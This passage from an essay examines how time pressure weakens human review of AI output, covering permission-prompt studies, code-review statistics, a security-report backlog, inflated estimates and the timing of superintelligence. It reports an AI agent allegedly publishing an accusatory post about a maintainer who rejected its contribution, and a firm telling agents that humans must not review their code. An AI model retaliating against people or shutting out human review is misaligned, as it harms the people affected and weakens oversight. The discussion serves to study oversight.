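A programmer who supervises AI agents may have to approve dozens of actions in an afternoon, whereas a doctor asking for an untested drug usually has one patient and one proposal. Few of the programmer's approvals are urgent in themselves, but delay still causes problems because AI produces work faster than people can read it, and unread work holds up other work. An agent that asks permission to run a command stops until somebody answers. A colleague may be unable to start the next task until someone approves the last one, and a security fix doesn't protect anyone until it is approved.

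### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose a reviewer has five hours a day for reviews and spends 15 minutes on each item, which is enough time for 20 items. If AI tools raise arrivals from 20 to 40 items a day, the reviewer can either cut the time to 7.5 minutes each or keep to 15 minutes and fall another 20 items behind every day. At 15 minutes each, the backlog reaches 400 items after four working weeks, and a new item waits 20 working days for review. To avoid both outcomes, the team has to find more reviewers or let some items go unread.

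The pressure starts before the reviewer falls behind. Items arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so a queue forms even when there is enough time on average. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average number of days from arrival to decision is:

1 / (items the reviewer can handle per day − items arriving per day)

If a reviewer can handle 20 items a day and 10 arrive, the average wait is a tenth of a day. If 19 arrive, it is a full day. Cutting the time spent on each item from 15 minutes to 13.5 then reduces the average wait to about a third of a day. This 10% cut in review time removes more than two-thirds of the wait, so it is very tempting and sometimes the right choice.

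Careful review also causes more delay when the queue is long. If 40 items are waiting, spending an extra 15 minutes on the first adds ten hours of waiting in total. As with the outbreak drug, though, delay does harm only when an item works. If a quarter of the items are faulty, the harmful delay is about seven and a half hours.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, used to ask users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure shows little on its own, because most commands are safe. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%. The rise could mean that users had become less careful or that the agent had improved.

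The company also tested attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). An automated classifier, an AI model that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

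| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so combining the two would have raised the classifier's result by about half a percentage point. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands about that often, their approval late in a session was almost no evidence that a command was safe.

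Anthropic published these results to justify an upcoming product change that would let the classifier replace most of the prompts by default. The experiment has weaknesses as evidence for that change. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own files were at risk, and people probably take more care with a live customer database. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, but they didn't know what the study measured. The classifier also had an easier task than in real use, because the commands were clearly dangerous. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 risky actions that agents had actually attempted, the classifier missed 17%. These weaknesses probably don't explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%, but the gap could be much smaller in real use.

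The company's other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The experiment is better evidence of fatigue or habit than of urgency. Anthropic did not vary the consequences of waiting, and the first prompt delayed the agent as much as the fiftieth. Urgency would explain the decline only if testers grew more eager to finish during the session. They may instead have learned from experience, since after 50 harmless prompts it is reasonable to expect another. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The remedy depends on the cause. A break may help a tired reviewer,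 and fewer prompts may help one who approves out of habit, but neither does much for a reviewer whose colleagues are waiting.

Some of the damage may outlast the session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people who hand over a task gradually lose the skills they need to check it. If they are right, a team that keeps the same number of reviewers will still get worse at reviewing.

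In June 2026, half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without an approval prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Skipping the prompts can be sensible. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to answer, so a user spends about 83 minutes answering prompts for every dangerous command. If the user catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, the prompts are worth the time only if a dangerous command would destroy more than about 10 hours of work. If the user catches 5%, that figure rises to about 28 hours. Few mistakes in a scratch folder would destroy that much work, but deleting a customer database would. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, which helps only if they read what they approve.

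Users still reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Rejecting a plan wastes little because the agent hasn't done the work yet, and users can judge a plan by whether it matches what they wanted. Many of these rejections are probably requests for a different approach and not responses to danger, so the 39% doesn't show that users would catch a harmful plan. But it does suggest that people engage more with one meaningful decision than with many small ones. Approving a plan also doesn't check how the agent carries it out, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

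### When people have no time to read

Two small studies from 2026 looked more directly at people in a hurry. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had done it. One said of rushing, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." Another said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

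The first person made a deliberate choice, perhaps a good one if the task was unimportant. The second didn't notice that they had stopped checking, so they couldn't have decided whether checking was worthwhile. Interviewees also checked less when little was at stake or when the AI had done well before. These accounts rely on people's memories of their own behavior, and 12 interviews can't show how common either pattern is.

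Dissanayake and colleagues then watched 36 people use a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they succeeded and 5.8 minutes when they did not.

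Part of the difference in time per item is a result of finding the defect, since fixing it takes time and participants had no time limit. The difference therefore doesn't show that halving the time per item makes people miss defects. More worryingly, in 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. A reviewer who has read too little may therefore not realize it, and may sincerely tell a manager that the review was adequate.

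An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI assistants, with a fixed cutoff for each stage. All three teams said they struggled to absorb what the assistants produced. One wrote that it had "no time to consume AI generated results", and two admitted to having "plowed ahead instead of vetting". Observers logged 33 exchanges with the assistants. The teams accepted the result in one and modified it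 in five, and the log contains no decision for the other 27.

People may have checked the results despite those 27 blanks, since some may have made the decision privately and the observers may have been too busy to record it. The study had no teams working without AI or with more time, so it cannot separate the effect of the assistants from that of the deadline. Nobody scored the papers, so the hurried work may have been adequate.

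One of the teams did what the earlier calculation would support. About half an hour in, it decided not to use AI to design its experiment, because it didn't have time to check everything and couldn't have recovered from a mistake at that stage.

### Twice as many changes, no more reversals

The best evidence from a real workplace is more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, proposed changes to code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. Ten months later, the number per developer had roughly doubled. The share that were *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly.

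The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares don't show how much the volume changed. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. So people kept reviewing carefully, but could only do so much of it. The number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

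Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-written changes more readily than others. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. The extra volume therefore brought the company both longer waits and less human review.

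The study found no sudden increase in problems, which suggests that not all of the lost scrutiny was essential. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes took effect. Perhaps much of the old review caught little, or the automated reviewers caught what people had stopped looking for. Either would mean that the company had loosened a check that was stricter than necessary.

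But reverts measure only a small part of what can go wrong. Developers often fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never be reverted. Reverts also come after the changes they undo, so the revert rate looks lower than it is while the number of changes is growing fast. Most importantly, someone has to notice a problem before reverting the change, and people who read less of the code may notice fewer problems, so a team could let more defects through and still record fewer reverts.

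He and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a loss of quality. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. Its public target resembled the FDA's review deadlines, because everyone could count the pull requests but not the defects that a missing review would have caught.

Human review is becoming less common elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development, where the share of changes formally reviewed by another person tended to fall as signs of automation increased. Among contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, that share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Some companies go further and prohibit human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes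 the instructions that one firm, StrongDM, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In the paper's own survey, developers who used AI reviewers did not report less difficulty keeping up.

### Security flaws that nobody has fixed

In software security, neither quick approval nor a long delay is safe. A maintainer who dismisses a real vulnerability report leaves users open to attack, but accepting a false one wastes scarce hours. Accepting a bad patch may leave the vulnerability open or create another.

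Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding such flaws, has two queues. The first forms before anyone contacts a maintainer. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The second forms at the projects that receive the reports, and a comparison with Anthropic's figures from May shows how fast it has grown.

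| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, the total number of reports grew by about 150 a week and the number of patches by about 23. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived. The real backlog is probably smaller, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some will be false alarms. Patches also take time, so they will always lag behind reports while reports are increasing.

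VulnCheck counts 217 fixed flaws, and the ledger behind that count lists another 4,866 as reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the higher count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. He also points out that VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain unfixed.

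Large companies with paid staff have coped better. Anthropic noted in May that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and The Next Web reports that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly fixes. But some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

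Saying no can also be unpleasant for a volunteer. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the plotting tool Matplotlib, turned down an AI agent's contribution because the project did not accept work from agents. The agent allegedly published a blog post accusing him of "ego and insecurity", though it apologised the next day.

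Leaving a real flaw open is becoming more dangerous. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, while the company's previous leading model produced two. Keeping a flaw secret gives limited protection because others can find it too. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counts 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Still, VulnCheck knows of hardly any Anthropic-found flaws that attackers have used, so waiting another week probably does little harm for most flaws.

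Publishing a hasty patch can leave users worse off than keeping the flaw secret, because a patch shows attackers where to look even if it doesn't fully fix the flaw. Mierczuk and colleagues found that AI-written patches are often incomplete.

Suppose a quick patch has a 60% chance of closing a flaw completely, while one that takes two more weeks has a 95% chance. If a published patch turns out to be incomplete, attackers have a 5% chance of exploiting the flaw in each of the four weeks it takes to repair the patch. The better choice depends on how likely an attack is during the wait:

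| Weekly chance of attack before any patch | Risk with the quick patch | Risk with the careful patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 2% |
| 5% | 8% | 11% |

If few attackers know about the flaw, the maintainer should take the two weeks. If attackers are already looking for it, the quick patch is safer even though it fails 40% of the time.

Maintainers therefore need to know which flaws are urgent, and the AI's own ratings are a poor guide. According to Garrity, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. If nearly every report is labelled urgent, the label does little to help maintainers choose which one to open first. Cornelißen adds that since 26 October, the maintainers of curl have accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what they call an "avalanche" of reports. This reserves private handling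 for serious flaws, but if someone underrates a serious flaw, attackers can read about it as soon as the maintainers can.

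## Proposals that promise very large benefits

Suppose someone claims that the outbreak drug would save 10,000 lives instead of 1,000, and that each week of waiting would lead to 200 deaths instead of 20. If the rest of the decision model stays the same, using the drug at once saves 2,790 lives on average, and running the ten-week trial first saves 2,259. The trial now saves 531 fewer lives than immediate use, whereas under the smaller claim it saved 117 more, even though nobody has learned anything new about the drug.

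This reversal depends on keeping the chance that the drug works, p, at 30%. If the bigger promise is ten times less likely to be true, p is 3%, and the trial saves about 199 lives on average, compared with 9 for using the drug at once. The expected benefit is still 300 lives, and each week of delay still loses six lives on average. But the trial is worth more than it was when the promise was modest, because the drug is now more likely to do only harm.

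The reversal also depends on the more powerful drug having the same side effects. If the harm were ten times larger too, the trial would be the better choice even at 30%.

So a reviewer needs to know how quickly p falls as the promised benefit grows. If p falls more slowly than the promised benefit rises, a large enough promised benefit will always justify skipping the trial in this model.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

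Anyone who compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. The top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example in which every option has a true value of zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of one. On average, the best of three options looks worth about 0.85, and the best of 30 about 2. By the same arithmetic, the best of 4,000 would look worth about 3.6. David Fajgenbaum's AI model ranked about 4,000 medicines in its search for a treatment for Castleman disease. The drug it ranked first seems to have worked, but a search through thousands of options will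 generally find larger overestimates as well as better drugs.

The curse is weaker when one option really is much better than the rest. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the estimation errors, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, more than twice the figure in the original paper. The best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. When the spacing is three standard deviations, the average disappointment is 0.07 standard deviations and the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time.

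The remedy is to reduce each claim according to how unreliable such claims are, which statisticians call *shrinkage*:

corrected estimate = claim × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true benefits of similar proposals, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors in the claims. This version of the formula holds if the benefits and the errors both follow a bell curve and the average proposal achieves nothing. If τ is 1 and σ is 2, the formula divides every claim by five, so a claim of 10 shrinks to 2.

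A bigger claim still gets a bigger corrected estimate, but the chance that the claim is fully true falls quickly. With the same τ and σ, a claim of 1 has about a 19% chance of being fully true, and a claim of 2 has less than 4%. If p is the chance that the whole promised benefit is real, doubling the promised benefit here divides p by about five.

A claim of 10 would have almost no chance of being fully true if true benefits and errors both followed bell curves, but they may not. True benefits are sometimes extreme. Three cancer approvals produced most of the benefit that Naci and colleagues found, and a reviewer who shrank every claim severely might have rejected those three. Fraud, a programming mistake or a missing comparison group can also produce extreme errors. How far to shrink a very large claim depends on whether extreme benefits or extreme errors are more common in its field.

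Shrinkage can also change which option is best. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label therefore gets five fewer coins than someone who picks the accurately labeled box.

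Reviewers rarely know τ and σ. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that people usually assume too wide a range of true values, and so correct too little. It also describes a remedy that doesn't require knowing the range, which is to choose an option using one set of estimates and then judge it with a new, independent set. The new estimates are right on average because their errors had no influence on the choice. This is a good reason to run another trial after a spectacular first one. Having an AI system reanalyse the data it used to pick a drug doesn't provide the same protection.

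### Early results and base rates

Medical research shows the same pattern. Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012), in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, looked at treatments whose first published trial had found a very large effect, with an odds ratio of at least five. Once they included other trials, 90% of those effects became smaller, and the median odds ratio fell from about 12 to about 4. An odds ratio of 4 is still large, so many of the treatments probably worked, but less well than they first seemed to.

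*Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* covers studies that linked a disease to something else, such as a gene. In 256 cases, a first study found a significant link and later research confirmed it, but 59% of those first studies overstated the link by more than half, and 38% by more than double. These were not treatment trials, but companies sometimes choose drug targets based on such links.

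In an emergency, the exaggeration may be worst when officials have the least other evidence. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* compared small and large randomized trials of the same treatments. The odds ratios were about 15% more favourable in small trials, and 19% more favourable in small trials published before the first large one. If a drug did nothing, those early trials would on average make it appear to cut the odds of a bad outcome by about a fifth. The small trials were also more prone to missing data and poor measurement, so correcting for chance alone would not be enough.

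Demanding a more impressive result can increase the exaggeration. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) discusses online experiments, in which companies often use the same data to choose a change and to estimate its effect. This tends to overstate the effect, especially when the data are noisy, the true effect is small, or the threshold for choosing a change is high, since a result needs more luck to pass a higher threshold. The headline figure for rentosertib came from only one of the three groups that took the drug. If the company highlighted that group because it did best, some of the improvement is probably luck.

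For a new drug, base rates give a more sober starting point. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase I, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. But only 4 of 10 had passed phase II, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works, which is about normal for the industry. With only ten drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Many drugs that pass phase II will then fail in phase III. *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (Hay et al., 2014) reports that about 60% of drugs in general pass phase III, at least twice the FDA figure cited earlier. Even at that higher rate, only about 24% of the drugs that enter phase II would pass both phases. AI may have made molecules safer without making it much easier to predict which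 ones will help patients.

Proposals at an earlier stage are even further from delivering benefits. In November 2026, OpenAI announced lab tests of proteins based on designs by its GPT-6.2 models. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*). That can be a very useful success rate in a laboratory, where researchers can test many designs and discard the failures. But binding to a target is only an early step towards a treatment, so the chance that any one design would help a patient is much lower than 11%.

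A small test can confirm a very large effect. The earlier sequential test took 37 patients on average to tell a 60% survival rate from a 40% one. If the rates were 80% and 20%, a reviewer could stop once the numbers of survivors and deaths differed by three. This would take about five patients on average and give the wrong answer 1.5% of the time.

If such a test took two weeks, checking first with the drug claimed to save 10,000 lives would save about 2,834 lives on average even with p at 30%, slightly more than the 2,790 saved by acting at once. A proposer who promises a dramatic effect on each patient therefore has a weaker excuse for skipping the test. Such a test doesn't help when the total benefit is large because millions of people would each gain a little, or when the benefit would take decades to appear. Testing five patients would also reveal very little about rare side effects.

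### When the proposer supplies the numbers

An AI system may supply the estimates of benefit and urgency along with the proposal. Suppose it doubles the estimated benefit of the original outbreak drug to 2,000 lives and the estimated loss from delay to 40 lives a week. The trial is still the better choice, as it is if the system instead overstates only the chance of success, as 45% rather than 30%. But if the system makes both mistakes, using the drug at once appears to save 735 lives and the trial 668. A reviewer who believes these numbers will skip the trial and lose 117 lives on average.

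An honest system can make both mistakes. If it wrongly concludes that a protein drives a disease, it will overestimate both the chance that blocking the protein will work and the number of people the treatment would help. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal the problem, because the arithmetic is correct.

A record of past estimates can help people judge new ones. The severity ratings that Garrity compared imply that maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical labels, and anyone who knows this can discount the next such label. A new kind of proposal seldom has a comparable record.

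A detailed explanation may make people more willing to accept an estimate. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people played hiring managers. They judged each candidate without help, then saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. In the second half of the task, they also had a rating of the candidate's personality, which mattered more than either education or experience. They knew that the AI didn't have this rating.

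| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when they knew more than it did | Accuracy gained from knowing more |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief reasoning | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive reasoning | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People in all three groups used the extra information, but those who could read the AI's reasoning used it less well, though only by a few points. When people knew nothing that the AI didn't, trusting it more made them slightly more accurate. But a doctor who has examined the patient, or a maintainer who knows how people use a program, knows something the AI doesn't, and in that situation the extra trust did harm.

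Letting people investigate doesn't necessarily solve this. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each person answered four questions alone, then questioned a chatbot and answered again. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right, and its answers were correct for exactly three of the four questions.

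On average, the probability that people gave to the chatbot's answer rose from 53% to 81%. It also rose when the answer was wrong, though by less. People's final accuracy was 71%, so they would have done better to accept all of the chatbot's answers, which were 75% accurate. Those who first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers did better when the chatbot was wrong, but no better overall. In a second study, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

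Both experiments in *Confirmation bias* used models that are now old, and a reviewer with expert knowledge might do better. It was also reasonable for people to move towards an adviser that was right three-quarters of the time. Neither Recchia and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues varied how large or urgent the promised benefit was, so their results don't show whether people check less when an AI tells them lives are at stake.

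### The timing of superintelligence

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may offer the largest benefit anyone has proposed, but it might also kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about this danger, now argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that waiting is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

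His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

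This is true for any x below about 97%. The result is the earlier cutoff H/(B + H) in another form. A failed launch loses 40 years and a successful one gains 1,360, so the launch needs only about a 3% chance of success to break even.

The promised 1,400 years should be shrunk towards a more modest estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. But the promise is so large that doubting it lowers the acceptable risk less than one might expect. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everyone has only a 10% chance of delivering the 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40. The highest acceptable risk is still about 77%. With a 1% chance, it would be about 25%.

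### How long to wait

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk. His later models let people wait while researchers make the technology safer. If the risk starts at 50%, his formula gives these results:

| Reduction in risk each year | Best wait | Remaining risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

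Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the danger faster than people who would have benefited die of ordinary causes. In the second row, delaying the launch a year past the date given would lower the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about two-thirds of them would have survived the launch, so the two effects roughly cancel out. If safety work is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

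Other assumptions change the length of the wait. In most of the models, people who value the near future more, or who dislike risking their lives, should wait longer. The old and the sick have less time left to live, so they should prefer an earlier launch.

Bostrom expects the fastest progress on safety just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the actual system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and then pausing before full use, often for months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice fits the earlier point about option value, since a pause is most useful when people are learning quickly. However, the case for hurrying through the earlier stage depends on rapid safety progress during the pause, which is an assumption of the model.

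The figure of 170,000 deaths a day also overstates the loss from waiting. If the risk of catastrophe is 32%, a launch could prevent at most about 116,000 deaths a day on average, and only if superintelligence stopped every death immediately. That is still an enormous loss. Bostrom's formula accounts for the chance of failure, but anyone who quotes only the daily death toll leaves that chance out.

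### Whose lives count, and who decides

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects most strongly to the calculation's exclusion of future people, which makes extinction no worse than the early death of everyone on Earth. He finds this exclusion especially strange coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

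This matters more than doubts about the 1,400 years. If extinction also counted as losing the next 10,000 years of human life at today's population, the highest acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97% to about 12%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concluded that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept higher risks. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on a moral judgement about future people, which safety testing cannot settle.

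Even for people alive now, average life expectancy leaves out a lot. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, killing just under 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement under the simple model. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Bostrom could reply that the simple model is only a starting point, and that a shared risk differs from deliberately sacrificing most people to benefit a few. But the example still shows that a higher average is not enough to make a launch acceptable.

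Häggström also thinks Bostrom ignores what people want. He guesses most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and Bostrom does allow for some aversion to risk. Häggström's point about consent is stronger. A patient can refuse surgery, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who refused. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, and notes that Bostrom never discusses consent.

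Bostrom acknowledges many of the limits. He leaves future generations for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His models treat the launch date as if somebody could simply choose it. He also accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Häggström regards the caveats about scope as a way to avoid responsibility, and fears that policymakers will take the conclusions literally.

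Pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early, push the work into secret military programmes, or become permanent. A company can pause alone only until its competitors catch up.

In Bostrom's most detailed model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly. The best policy is to launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. He adds that the tests are useful only if decision-makers can and will act on the results. That could be difficult if each failed test means another year of waiting, during which about 62 million people would die.

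## Ways to review quickly without checking less

Much of the time between a proposal and a decision is spent on things other than checking, such as waiting for money, staff or paperwork. Cutting that time doesn't make the review less accurate. In March 2020 the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine on very weak evidence within a day of the request. That December it authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine, less than a year after scientists identified the virus, based on a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers.

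### Risking money instead of accuracy

A vaccine company normally finishes one phase of trials before it pays for the next, and expands production only once it knows the vaccine works. Much of this caution protects the company's money rather than its volunteers. In 2020 companies overlapped the phases, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. MoFo's *FDA establishes clear requirements for COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) describes an American deal with AstraZeneca worth up to $1.2 billion for at least 300 million doses. The first deliveries could have come in October 2020, although the phase III trial of about 30,000 people was only due to start that summer.

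If the vaccine had failed, the doses would have been worthless. Suppose early production costs $1 billion, the vaccine has a 40% chance of working, and having doses ready saves 10,000 lives if it does. On average, early production wastes $600 million and saves 4,000 lives, which is $150,000 wasted per life saved. When delay does more harm, it makes sense to waste more money this way, and the trial can stay as strict as before.

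### Publishing the standard first

In June 2020 the FDA announced two conditions for how well a COVID-19 vaccine would have to work (Mezher, 2020, *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*). The vaccine had to prevent at least 50% of cases in a placebo-controlled trial, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 30%, so that a company could not pass on a lucky result from a small trial. A vaccine that prevented exactly 50% of cases would have needed about 150 cases among the volunteers to meet the second condition.

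In October the agency added that at least half of the volunteers had to be two months past their final dose. It also wanted at least five severe cases in the placebo group, according to GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). Krause and Gruber, two of the FDA's vaccine officials, explained the choice of two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020). Side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks. The earliest antibodies peak within about four weeks, so a shorter trial could make brief protection look more lasting than it is.

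Accepting two months of safety data was still a concession to urgency. The FDA generally wants six months before it fully licenses a vaccine, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months for emergency use. RAPS reports that one member of the FDA's advisory committee asked, "Isn't two months a little short?" But the agency had said how far it was lowering the standard, and why, before anyone knew which vaccines would benefit.

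The two-month rule made authorization before the presidential election on 3 November unlikely. Amid reports that the White House had blocked the guidance, the FDA put some of its advice in public briefing papers for the advisory committee, then issued the guidance itself a few hours later, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). Two administration officials denied that anyone had blocked it. PharmExec's *Industry backs clear FDA standards for COVID vaccine authorization* (2020) reports that vaccine makers supported a clear standard.

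Once the rule was published, a politician who wanted approval on less data would have had to ask an official to break a rule that any journalist could look up. Without a published rule, an official under pressure could have accepted five weeks of data and called it a judgement about the evidence. Setting a standard in advance also stops reviewers from choosing the test after they have seen the results. A useless product with a 2.5% chance of passing any one test has about a 12% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

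The rule probably caused little delay. Pfizer announced strong results on 9 November and reached the two-month mark about ten days later. The FDA then took three weeks to review the application, longer than the rule had delayed it.

Publishing a standard doesn't always work, though. The FDA approved aducanumab despite its own published guidance on amyloid. The vaccine rule may have held because it set a number anyone could check and the companies wanted the public to trust their vaccines.

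A standard chosen early can also be wrong. The FDA issued *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) without first asking for public comment because of the emergency. It later dropped the 50% minimum for effectiveness, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*. Changing a standard is fine as long as the change isn't a response to the results it will be used to judge.

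### A large trial in under 100 days

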